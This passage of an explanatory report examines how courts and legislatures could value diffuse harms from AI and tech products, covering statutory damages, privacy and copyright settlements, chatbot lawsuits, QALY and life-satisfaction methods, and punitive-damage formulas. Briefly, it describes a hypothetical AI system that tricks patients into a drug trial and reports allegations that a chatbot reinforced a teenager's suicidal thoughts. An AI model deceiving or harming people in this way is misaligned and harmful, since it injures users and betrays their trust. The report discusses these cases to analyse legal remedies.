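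A cap or scale also helps when the company is small. A startup with 10 million users may have almost no money to pay them, and a judgment for billions would only bankrupt it. The facial recognition company Clearview AI tried to settle its BIPA cases without an ordinary cash fund, but an appeals court rejected the deal, as Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reported.

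### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process only loosely limits how far a fixed sum can exceed the harm. In 1919 the Supreme Court considered the case of a railroad that had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each. An Arkansas law allowed damages of $50 to $300, and each passenger won $75, about 114 times her loss. The Court upheld the awards. It would strike down only a sum "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable," and it thought legislators could consider the public's interest in honest fares as well as the passenger's loss.

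A ratio of 33 looks safe by that standard, but the 1919 case involved two passengers, and modern courts have also considered the total award. In *Golan v. FreeEats* (2019), a company had made about 3.2 million recorded calls to promote a film, and the law set damages at $500 a call. A federal appeals court agreed that the resulting $1.6 billion was unconstitutional and approved $32 million, or $10 a call. In 2022 another appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award for illegal marketing calls in light of the total.

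These decisions make ruinous awards less likely, but they provide no formula. The figure of $10 for a recorded call, for example, did not come from measuring the annoyance the call caused. A company facing a $10 billion claim can expect a court to reduce it, but cannot predict whether the result will be $100 million or $1 billion.

The other constitutional limit concerns who can sue in federal court. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A jury awarded each of the 8,185 class members $984.22 in statutory damages, plus punitive damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that every class member needs "Article III standing" to collect damages, according to Hinshaw's *In Significant Check on Federal Consumer Class Actions*. Article III of the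 Constitution limits the cases federal courts can hear, and the Court read it to require a concrete harm.

TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of the class members to businesses, and those people could recover damages. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files but could not recover for it, because no business had received it during the period covered by the lawsuit. The Court compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a drawer. At the jury's figure per person, statutory damages for the false alerts fell from $8.1 million to $1.8 million.

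This is a serious problem for people whose chatbot messages leak. If only the security researcher read the exposed messages in the Chat & Ask AI case, most users are in the same position as the 6,332. Users whose messages went to tracking companies have a stronger case, because someone else received them. The risk that a criminal will one day use the messages is not enough for damages alone, although the fear it causes might be, according to a later JD Supra article. But asking 25 million people to show that they were afraid would require the individual proof that statutory damages were meant to avoid.

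Covington's *US Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III* (2021) predicted that the ruling would make it harder to bring class actions over violations that caused no concrete harm. Facebook and other companies had wanted the Court to go further, and in a brief they attacked the reasoning that had allowed the face-tagging case to go ahead. But federal courts have continued to hear BIPA cases, because collecting someone's fingerprint without consent can be a concrete harm in itself. In June 2026, a judge allowed a class action against Universal Intermodal, one of the employers in the appeal that Brennan decided.

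State courts can set their own rules on who may sue, and Illinois requires no harm beyond the violation itself. In a 2020 case over a vending machine that used fingerprints, the company argued that the plaintiff had suffered a concrete injury because it wanted to be in federal court, while she denied it because she preferred state court. A state legislature can therefore make invisible losses worth suing over, but Congress can do so only for losses that federal judges consider concrete.

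### How a range shapes a settlement

A fixed sum affects cases that never reach judgment, because both sides use it to work out what they could win or lose. *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest example involving an AI company. It concerns copyright, not privacy or distress, but the arithmetic would be similar under any law with a statutory range.

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training its Claude models on books was lawful, but that this did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. Copyright law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is willful. Only books with a timely copyright registration qualified for the class, which covered about 482,000 works. A few months before the trial date, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

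| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

Anthropic paid four times the copyright minimum, whereas Facebook paid less than a tenth of BIPA's lower sum. One likely reason is that Anthropic had already lost an important ruling on the pirated copies, while Facebook was being sued under an untested law. Another is that a court generally has to award at least the $750 minimum once an author with a qualifying book proves ordinary infringement, but a judge in a BIPA case may be able to award less than $1,000.

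The settlement is weak evidence of what the authors lost. A typical book might cost $20, so the payment was around 150 times the price of a copy. Authors could reply that they lost the chance to negotiate a license, which might be worth far more than one sale. The statutory range let both sides settle without resolving how much the authors lost. If Congress had set the minimum at $75, the two sides would probably have settled the same facts for much less.

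Applying copyright law's statutory minimum of $750 to each of the 25 million users in the Chat & Ask AI leak would give $18.75 billion, far more than a typical app developer could pay. Anthropic could raise $1.5 billion for its copyright settlement, but a damages range that leads to a workable settlement with a large AI company may bankrupt a small one.

### Sums written for AI harms

Legislators have started to set amounts for harms that AI systems cause. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

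Tying the sum to specific duties avoids one problem with paying for distress. A company that removes a feature to protect teenagers does not owe $1,000 to each teenager who misses it, because removing it breaks no rule. But the law repeats the phrase that caused the dispute in Illinois. If a company never gives the required reminders to a 15-year-old who chats for four hours a day, lawyers could argue over whether it committed one violation in a year or 365, and so whether it owes $1,000 or $365,000. California could prevent that dispute by copying Illinois's amendment.

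The law also requires an "injury in fact," so a user who merely missed a reminder would recover nothing. This makes the law less useful than BIPA for diffuse harms. A family whose child attempted suicide would have actual damages far above $1,000, while a user who felt slightly worse would struggle to prove an injury. The fixed sum therefore matters mainly for people who can prove an injury but not damages above $1,000.

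The sums are much higher for sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. California allows $1,500 to $50,000, and up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A 2025 amendment, AB 621, raised the maximums to these amounts and extended liability to companies that knowingly help deepfake sites operate. The federal DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 when the images are connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Take It Down Act, which became law in 2025, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request but gives victims no fixed payment.

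High sums are easier to defend here than in the Apple case because the victim knows she has been harmed, the injury can be severe, and a typical defendant has made images of only a few people. High sums are harder to defend when the defendant is a company whose image generator thousands of strangers have misused. For 10,000 victims, California's ordinary range runs from $15 million to $500 million, so a judge would still have to decide most of the amount.

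Other proposals rely on fines, which usually go to the government. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots and minors, provided for fines of up to $100,000 as introduced in October 2025. Any federal bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. New York's companion chatbot law allows the state to seek up to $15,000 a day. A daily fine does not grow with the number of users, which avoids the aggregation problem but charges a company with 1,000 users as much as one with 100 million.

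None of these sums would work for a decline in trustworthy news, because a fixed sum has to be set per item or per person. A legislature could charge $1,000 for each false video, but a video that fools nobody would cost as much as one that changes an election. It could award each voter $10, but someone would still have to show that a particular company had harmed them all.

### Setting the figures by public ranking

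The amounts in these laws are inconsistent with one another. Illinois allows up to $5,000 for a faceprint that Apple may be unable to read, while California's fixed sum is $1,000 when a chatbot company has no suicide-prevention procedure, a violation few people would consider less serious.

Murray Rutherford, Jack Knetsch and Thomas Brown proposed a way to avoid such results in *Assessing Environmental Losses* (1998). Knetsch had helped run the Vancouver survey in which the value of rescue equipment fell from $123 to $14 depending on the question. The three thought people could judge which of two losses is worse more reliably than they could put a price on either. They wanted to use those judgments to build a *damage schedule*, a list of payments fixed before any accident. Workers' compensation laws already contain such lists, with a set payment for losing a thumb and a larger one for losing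 a hand.

Researchers show each person two losses at a time and ask which is more serious. Four losses make six pairs, and ten make 45. A loss's score is the percentage of its comparisons in which people judged it more serious. Legislators or regulators then assign amounts of money to the scores. Respondents don't have to put a price on anything, so people who would say yes to any amount in a contingent valuation survey can't inflate the result. The NOAA panel used a similar idea when it suggested comparing each new spill with a few carefully valued ones.

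Turning scores into dollars is the difficult step. Suppose a survey about AI harms produced the scores below, and a legislature set damages at $100 for the least serious harm and $50,000 for the most serious. It could set the amounts in between by adding about $587 for each point, or by raising the amount about 7.6 percent for each point.

| Harm to one person | Comparisons won | Same dollars per point | Same percentage per point |
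|---|---|---|---|
| Email address posted online | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| Chat titles sent to tracking companies | 25% | $8,900 | $300 |
| Chats about health posted online | 70% | $35,300 | $8,000 |
| Sexual deepfake shared at school | 95% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Both columns follow the public's ranking, but the payment for chat titles is 30 times larger in one than in the other. The scores don't show which payment is right, because a harm that wins 25 percent of comparisons isn't necessarily two and a half times as bad as one that wins 10 percent. Scores also depend on which other harms are on the list. If researchers added five trivial harms, chat titles would win more often without being any more harmful.

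A legislature could reduce the guesswork by setting more of the amounts itself. Courts and insurers have some experience with the cost of harms such as blackmail and identity theft, so those harms could serve as reference points in the middle of the list. The remaining amounts would be rough, but their order would be defensible, and companies would know them in advance.

A schedule is least accurate for people whose losses are far from typical. If a company leaks two users' chats about their health, one may be barely affected and the other may be unable to work for a year. Illinois's law lets victims claim their actual damages when these are larger, but this protects the second user only if a court can decide what her year of distress was worth.

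## Assessing each victim's distress in court

Judges and juries can assess each victim's distress individually. If two users' chats about their health leak, a court can hear from each user and her doctor and read her medical records from before the leak. It can then award far more to the user who could not work for a year than to the one who was upset for a weekend.

For generations, judges and juries have awarded general damages for losses that have no market price, such as a month of panic attacks after a car crash, an assault or a botched operation. A user harmed by a chatbot can ask for the same kind of award, and courts can assess it with their existing methods.

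The baseline is also easier to establish for one person, even a companion chatbot user who was already unwell. Under the common law's "eggshell skull" rule, a company that injures an unusually fragile person must compensate her for the whole injury, but not for symptoms she would have had anyway. Her own medical history is better evidence of what those symptoms are than an average for all the teenagers in a state.

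### How courts reach a figure

American juries get very little guidance on how much to award. California's standard jury instruction is that "no fixed standard exists for deciding the amount of these noneconomic damages" and that jurors should use their judgment and common sense. If the award is excessive, the judge can order a new trial unless the plaintiff accepts a smaller amount. In New York, appeals courts compare an award with those in similar cases and can change it if it differs greatly from them.

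In England, judges decide almost all injury claims, and they start from brackets that the Judicial College, which trains judges, compiles from past awards. The 2024 edition of its guidelines gives these ranges for general psychiatric harm:

| Level | Typical case | Bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Marked problems and a very poor outlook | £66,920 to £141,240 |
| Moderately severe | Significant problems but a better outlook | £23,270 to £66,920 |
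| Moderate | Marked improvement by the time of trial | £7,150 to £23,270 |
| Less severe | Shorter illness, with some effect on sleep and daily life | £1,880 to £7,150 |

The judge chooses a bracket by considering how well the victim copes with work and daily life, how her relationships have suffered, whether treatment is likely to help and how vulnerable she will remain. The judge then sets a figure within the bracket by comparing reported cases. The brackets do not depend on what caused the illness, so an English judge could apply them to depression caused by a chatbot even without earlier chatbot cases.

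The brackets show what judges have awarded, which may not be what the injury is worth. In 1999 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended multiplying awards for serious injuries by between 1.5 and 2. The Court of Appeal responded in *Heil v Rankin* (2000) by raising the largest awards by about a third and leaving those below £10,000 unchanged. This was a policy decision, since the injuries themselves had not become worse.

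### How much awards vary

Randall Bovbjerg, Frank Sloan and James Blumstein studied about 900 American jury verdicts in *Valuing Life and Limb in Tort* (1989). Injury severity explained only about two-fifths of the variation in awards, and within one level of severity the largest award could be dozens of times the smallest. Some of that spread was probably justified, since the nine-point severity scale puts quite different injuries at the same level, but it is hard to believe that all of it was.

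Experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same case. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get* (1996), Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein had students read about a woman who blamed her cancer on a contraceptive pill, and varied only the amount her lawyer requested. Although her suffering was the same in every version, the average award rose from about $1,000 when the lawyer asked for $100 to about $36,000 for a request of $20,000 and about $440,000 for a request of $5 million. The students decided alone rather than as a jury, and real defendants argue for a lower number, so the effect in court may differ.

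People seem to disagree less about how bad a wrong is than about how much money to award for it. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 Texans to judge cases for punitive damages. The respondents largely agreed on which conduct was more outrageous and deserved more punishment, but their dollar awards were erratic. Compensation may differ somewhat from punishment, but jurors setting either must turn a feeling about severity into money with no scale to guide them.

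Giving jurors a scale appears to make their awards more consistent. In *Reducing Variability in Civil Jury Awards*, Michael Saks and colleagues (1997) gave mock jurors different kinds of guidance. Examples of past awards, or an average together with a range, made awards less varied without raising or lowering them overall. A cap on its own made awards for minor injuries larger and more varied, probably because jurors treated the maximum as a hint about how much to award.

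This is good evidence for showing juries a bracket, though it comes from simulated cases. Comparing England with the United States can't isolate the effect of brackets, because in England judges also decide the amount. *Assessment of damages ex machina?* suggests that machine learning could find patterns in past awards and help judges make new ones more consistent, as long as a human still decides. But if past courts undervalued distress, such a tool, like the brackets, would help carry that error into new awards.

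### Lost years of health

Two proposals would base awards on something other than past awards. In the first, Vaia Karapanou and Louis Visscher's *Towards a Better Assessment of Pain and Suffering Damages* (2010) proposed using the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) for general damages. Health economists use this unit to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year of illness falls in between.

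Suppose a user becomes seriously depressed, her quality of life falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and she recovers after two years. She has lost 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 QALYs. The UK Treasury has valued a QALY at £70,000 when weighing public projects, which would give her £42,000.

The Judicial College brackets provide a rough check on the QALY method. A claimant who has largely recovered by the time of trial would usually fall in the moderate bracket, which has a maximum of £23,270. The QALY method would award her almost twice that. But for many years NICE, the body that decides which drugs England's health service should buy, treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as good value. At £20,000 per QALY, she would get £12,000, which is well within the bracket.

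The choice between £20,000 and £70,000 is the main weakness of the method. Neither figure was designed to compensate someone for a wrong. NICE's figure reflects what a health service can afford. The Treasury's reflects what people would pay for better health, so it has some of the same problems as valuing seabirds. They are less serious here, because people know much more about their own health than about seabirds, and because one value per QALY would apply to every claimant. A legislature could set that value once, and claimants with similar injuries would then get similar awards.

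The quality weights may not account for *adaptation*, people's tendency to get used to a change in their lives. Researchers often get the weights by asking members of the public to imagine an illness. People who live with a disability tend to rate their lives higher than outsiders expect, so awards based on outsiders' ratings may be too high. Depression may be an exception, because low mood is the illness itself and the public may underestimate how bad it is.

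The usual questionnaires are also crude measures of a victim's distress. The EQ-5D, one of the most common, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A man whose colleagues have read his leaked messages might feel humiliated every day and still tick "slightly anxious."

### Lost life satisfaction

The second proposal starts with surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers estimate how much an injury lowers the score and how much extra income raises it. The award is the extra income that would offset the drop. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee set out the method for bereavement in *Death, Happiness, and the Calculation of Compensatory Damages* (2008), and described their compensation figures as illustrative.

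Each doubling of income tends to raise satisfaction by a similar number of points, so the formula is:

extra income per year = current income × (2^(F / D) − 1)

F is the fall in satisfaction, and D is the number of points a doubling of income adds to it. To illustrate how much the result depends on D, suppose a user earns $40,000 a year and losing an AI companion lowers her satisfaction by half a point.

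| Points gained when income doubles | Extra income needed per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $40,000 |
| 0.25 | $120,000 |
| 0.125 | $600,000 |

Published estimates of how much income affects satisfaction vary widely, partly because some researchers compare richer people with poorer ones while others follow the same people as their incomes change. In many of these studies the effect is weak, so it takes a very large sum to offset even a small fall in satisfaction. A court should not award $600,000 a year for a half-point fall when another respectable study would have supported $40,000.

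Under the formula, richer victims would also receive more. Someone earning $400,000 would need ten times as much to offset the same fall in satisfaction. A court could avoid this by using the average income for everyone.

A more basic objection is that people adapt to their injuries. In a separate 2008 study, Oswald and Powdthavee found that people regained about half of the life satisfaction they had lost to a moderate disability and about 30 percent of what they had lost to a severe one. An award based on satisfaction would therefore shrink over time, even if the victim still could not walk. Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger have argued that, because of such adaptation, courts should stop awarding damages for the enjoyment of life that disability supposedly destroys. Peter Ubel and George Loewenstein reply in *Pain and Suffering Awards* (2008) that people value their abilities for reasons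 other than happiness, so a person who loses her legs has lost something of value even if she is cheerful.

Ubel and Loewenstein are right about lost legs, but their point matters less for many injuries caused by chatbots. If a user grieves for a deleted companion for three months and then feels as well as before, it seems reasonable to compensate her for those three months.

Proving those three months would be harder. Few people record their life satisfaction before an injury, and a trial may take place years later, when the victim has to remember how she felt and has a financial reason to remember feeling worse than she did. If the court instead uses the average fall in life satisfaction from a survey of other people, it loses the main advantage of assessing her individually. Of the two measures, the QALY looks more useful because a doctor can at least assess symptoms and the result is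 less sensitive to a change in any one estimate.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The jury in the best-known recent case used neither method. In March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, it returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google (Herrera, 2026, *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial*). The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child and that this had harmed her mental health. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The companies were also denied a new trial (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*).

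The jury held Meta 70 percent responsible, so Meta's share of the $6 million was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. Only half of the total was meant to compensate the woman for what she lost, and the rest was punitive damages, so citing $6 million as the value of her injury would double it. The $3 million in compensation is still more than ten times the top of England's bracket for severe psychiatric harm, although it may also cover costs such as treatment.

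Her case was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps the two sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. It has had little company:

- In July, a Florida teenager withdrew his suit against Meta five days before trial, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*.
- In August, a girl dropped her test case too, according to Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026).
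- In October, Meta settled with two plaintiffs whose trial was due in November, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*.
- In November, Snap reached its own settlements with two plaintiffs during jury selection, which ended the second trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

One verdict is a poor basis for valuing thousands of claims. Another jury might have awarded $300,000 or $30 million on the same evidence, and the cases that ended early may have been stronger or weaker than hers. Trying many more cases would produce a better average, but 1,000 five-week trials would take one courtroom about 96 years.

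### Chatbot cases

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexualized relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. One of her claims was for *intentional infliction of emotional distress*, which lets someone sue over distress itself when the defendant's conduct was outrageous.

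In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway dismissed that claim. She wrote that under Florida law, conduct outrageous enough for such a claim typically involves offensive physical contact, and all of Setzer's interactions were through electronic devices. The conduct was also directed at him, and his mother was not present. On this reasoning, almost no user or parent in Florida could bring this kind of claim against a chatbot company, however severe their distress.

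Conway let most of the other claims continue, including negligence and product liability for defects in the app's design. Florida's wrongful death law lets the parents of a dead child recover for their own mental pain, so a jury could still have put a value on Garcia's grief after the separate distress claim had failed. The parties settled instead, and the court dismissed the case in October 2026, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

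Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the same month. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds." The lawsuits may have contributed to the failure, but they were not the only cause.

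Character.ai is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In general, people with claims must then seek payment from the sale proceeds instead of from the new owner. On December 2, the company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). One buyer offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a license and some other assets. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

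The bids total about $52 million. Nine verdicts the size of the Los Angeles one would exceed that, even if the company had no other creditors. Carefully assessing each victim's distress does little for her if the company cannot pay the damages.

OpenAI has far more money and faces many more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four suits filed in San Francisco on October 14 by people who say its products harmed them. The same legal group had already filed a dozen others, and a California court is handling many of them together. Unless they settle first, these suits could show what juries think psychological harm from a chatbot is worth.

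State governments have also sued, starting with Florida on June 1 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states followed in October, and California sued in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*).

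These suits are unlikely to produce a value for distress. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can often win penalties for deception without showing how badly any particular user suffered, and the penalties may be unrelated to that suffering. In the states' case against Meta, the two sides estimated the proper penalty at $1.4 trillion and $4 million, and the judge called both extreme, according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

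### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some of these claims easier to bring. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An older chatbot can also come under the new rules if the company substantially modifies it after that date.

Under the directive, a victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that her account is likely. This may be the most useful part of the directive for someone trying to explain how a chatbot worsened her depression.

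The directive counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. Its preamble describes a condition that a doctor has certified, that affects the victim's general health and that could require treatment. A user with diagnosed depression could therefore qualify, but a user who felt miserable for a month after her AI companion changed probably could not. According to the preamble, an invasion of privacy does not by itself create liability under the directive either, so the millions of people whose data was leaked would have to rely on data protection law unless the leak made them ill.

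Even for those who qualify, the directive sets no amounts. It requires compensation for financial losses, such as therapy costs and lost income, but leaves compensation for suffering to each country's law, so two users with the same illness and the same chatbot can receive very different sums in different countries.

### Mild distress and large numbers

Diagnosis requirements are also common outside the directive. English negligence law generally compensates psychological harm only if it amounts to a recognized psychiatric illness, and many American states restrict claims for distress without a physical injury. These rules exclude some real suffering, but they also keep courts from having to decide whether a leak upset each of 10 million people, and by how much. If the typical user's worry is worth $10, a $2,000 psychiatric report to prove it would cost 200 times the loss.

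Grouping the claims does not solve this if each person's distress still needs proof. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent. He sought the same sum for each user and had suggested £750, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because the law required proof of what each person had suffered, which the uniform sum was a way to avoid.

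Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a different approach in November 2024, after outsiders had collected Facebook users' data and published it online. It ruled that losing control of personal data can be a compensable harm in itself, without proof of fear or misuse, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. The leak affected around 6 million people in Germany, so the total could reach €600 million if they all claimed. Users who can prove psychological effects may receive more, but for everyone else the €100 works much like a fixed sum set by judges rather than legislators.

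## Charging for expected harm instead of measured loss

Germany's €100 figure treats the leak itself as the loss, so nobody has to show how it affected each user. Some economists and lawyers would go further and charge a company for the risk it created, even if nobody suffered. *Expected harm* is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a chatbot company leaves its database open, creating a 10 percent chance that criminals find the messages and cause $750 million of harm, the expected harm is $75 million.

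Charging every such company $75 million should deter carelessness about as well as charging $750 million to the one in ten whose messages criminals find. It is also more practical, because more companies could pay it and nobody has to trace the victims. In the Chat & Ask AI case, a regulator could charge for the open database without knowing whether anyone besides the security researcher had looked at it. But the law would have to choose one charge or the other, because if companies paid $75 million for the risk and still owed $750 million after a theft, they would pay, on average, twice the harm.

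Someone has to estimate the 10 percent, which is difficult. Juries could do it when they award punitive damages, officials when they set taxes and fines, and a compensation fund when it works out how much to collect from the industry.

### Multiplying damages when most victims never sue

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should then equal the harm divided by the chance that a court holds the injurer liable. The chatbot company in the earlier example could prevent $10 million of harm by spending $2 million on security, but had only a one-in-five chance of losing in court. Under this rule, it would owe $50 million if it lost: $10 million in compensation and $40 million in punitive damages. Its expected payment would rise from $2 million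 to $10 million, so it would buy the security.

Under this theory, how badly the company behaved matters little. Calandrillo (2012) argued that courts should award punitive damages even without egregious conduct if the defendant had previously escaped liability, and that they should not impose enormous awards merely because the conduct was offensive. Polinsky and Shavell doubted that punitive damages punish the right people in a corporation, since shareholders and customers often pay instead of the employees responsible.

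A jury would need evidence about the chance that the defendant would escape liability. For a company that dumps toxic waste at night, Polinsky and Shavell suggested putting sensors on the road to estimate how often a witness would drive past. A privacy regulator might compare the leaks that security researchers find with the leaks that companies report. Small chances of liability are the hardest to estimate and affect the award the most. For a $1 million harm, a one-in-50 chance of liability gives an award of $50 million and a one-in-100 chance gives $100 million, and a jury will seldom have enough evidence to distinguish the two.

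*Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) describes a case that illustrates the danger. New York City jail staff illegally strip-searched Debra Ciraolo under a policy they had applied to about 65,000 people. A jury awarded her $19,645 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. If only one victim in 65,000 would ever sue, the multiplier would make the city pay almost $1.3 billion. An appeals court threw out the punitive damages because cities are immune from them. Other victims then brought a class action, and the city agreed to pay $50 million for about 50,000 searches, or roughly $1,000 each.

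Settlements can understate harm, but a gap this large is a reason for caution. The one-in-65,000 estimate was wrong as soon as other victims sued, and Ciraolo's loss may have been much larger than most victims'. The first successful lawsuit over a chatbot leak would probably lead more victims to sue too.

### Paying other victims

Under the multiplier, the jury sets the amount and the plaintiff normally keeps all of it. Sharkey thinks part of the money should go to the other people the defendant harmed. She calls this part *societal damages* and treats it as compensation instead of punishment. A jury would first compensate the plaintiff, then hear evidence about people with similar injuries and set an amount for a fund that those people could claim from.

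When the victims are too hard to identify, Sharkey would let a legislature set the multiplier. It might charge five times compensatory damages for one kind of insurance fraud and put the extra money into a program that helps people with insurance problems. When she wrote, eight states already sent part of some punitive awards to public funds. Courts have occasionally done this without a statute. Ohio's supreme court directed $20 million, minus lawyers' fees, from a $30 million punitive award against a health insurer to a cancer research fund, according to FindLaw.

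Sharkey would even consider paying people whose injuries are too slight to support a lawsuit. In her example, a woman sued over sexual harassment at a Nebraska truck stop, and evidence at trial indicated that the same man had harassed four of her colleagues. A jury could also set an amount for each colleague. The same approach could compensate companion chatbot users who felt miserable for a month but had no diagnosis.

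One objection to societal damages is that courts exclude slight injuries on purpose. Sharkey replies that a court order to stop illegal conduct already benefits people who could not have sued. That is a good argument that a court may help them, but a jury awarding societal damages would also have to value the distress of thousands of people it had never met, which a court order doesn't require.

### A formula for losses no court can compensate

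The multiplier works only if a court could in principle compensate the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is concerned with AI catastrophes that would leave no company able to pay and perhaps no court to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes collecting the money beforehand, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

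His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. They would receive compensation for the illness and a share of the charge for the worse things a deceptive system might have done. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates that share as:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
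- N is the total expected harm from the company's conduct that courts could not in practice compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the same conduct that courts could compensate.
- EP is the elasticity of the uncompensable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
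- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Weil designed the formula for catastrophes, but a court could use the same arithmetic for mild distress that costs too much to prove. Suppose a companion app's design is expected to cause $1 billion of such distress. The app also makes 100 users seriously depressed, and each wins $500,000 in compensation. N is $1 billion, CT is $50 million and each plaintiff has 1 percent of the compensable harm. If all their injuries are linked equally closely to the wider distress, EP / EA is 1 and each plaintiff receives $1 billion × 0.01 × 1 = $10 million in punitive damages. A plaintiff whose injury had half the average elasticity would receive $5 million.

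The 100 plaintiffs together receive $1 billion, so the company pays for the distress of millions of users who never go to court. But those users receive nothing, while each plaintiff gets 20 times her compensation. A legislature could direct most of the money to Sharkey's kind of fund without weakening the deterrent.

The company cannot reduce the charge much by preventing only some of the injuries that lead to lawsuits. If it prevents half the cases of depression but none of the milder distress, each of the 50 remaining plaintiffs has 2 percent of the compensable harm and receives $20 million, so the total is still $1 billion. But if it prevents all 100 cases, it pays nothing. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged that companies might eliminate the injuries that serve as warning signs without doing much about the larger danger.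 He thinks this makes the elasticity term especially important, though the term has no effect when there is no plaintiff.

Weil's plan also depends on small cases being much more common than catastrophes. *Your AI Breaks It?* estimates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 small cases for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. Companion chatbots have already led to many lawsuits, so a shortage of small cases may be less of a problem for distress than for the disasters Weil has in mind.

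The formula cannot be applied to lost trust in the news. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI misinformation or election interference, though he doubts that these risks are large.

### Limits on punitive awards

Weil's $10 million award would probably be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah couple won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from their car insurer. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would survive, and that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount. Utah's supreme court then cut the punitive damages to about $9 million.

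In Weil's formula, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is N / CT when all the injuries have the same elasticity. The table keeps N at $1 billion and the plaintiff's share at 1 percent, so she always receives $10 million in punitive damages.

| Total compensable harm | Plaintiff's compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $10 million | 100 to 1 |
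| $50 million | $500,000 | $10 million | 20 to 1 |
| $111 million | $1.11 million | $10 million | About 9 to 1 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 1 to 1 |

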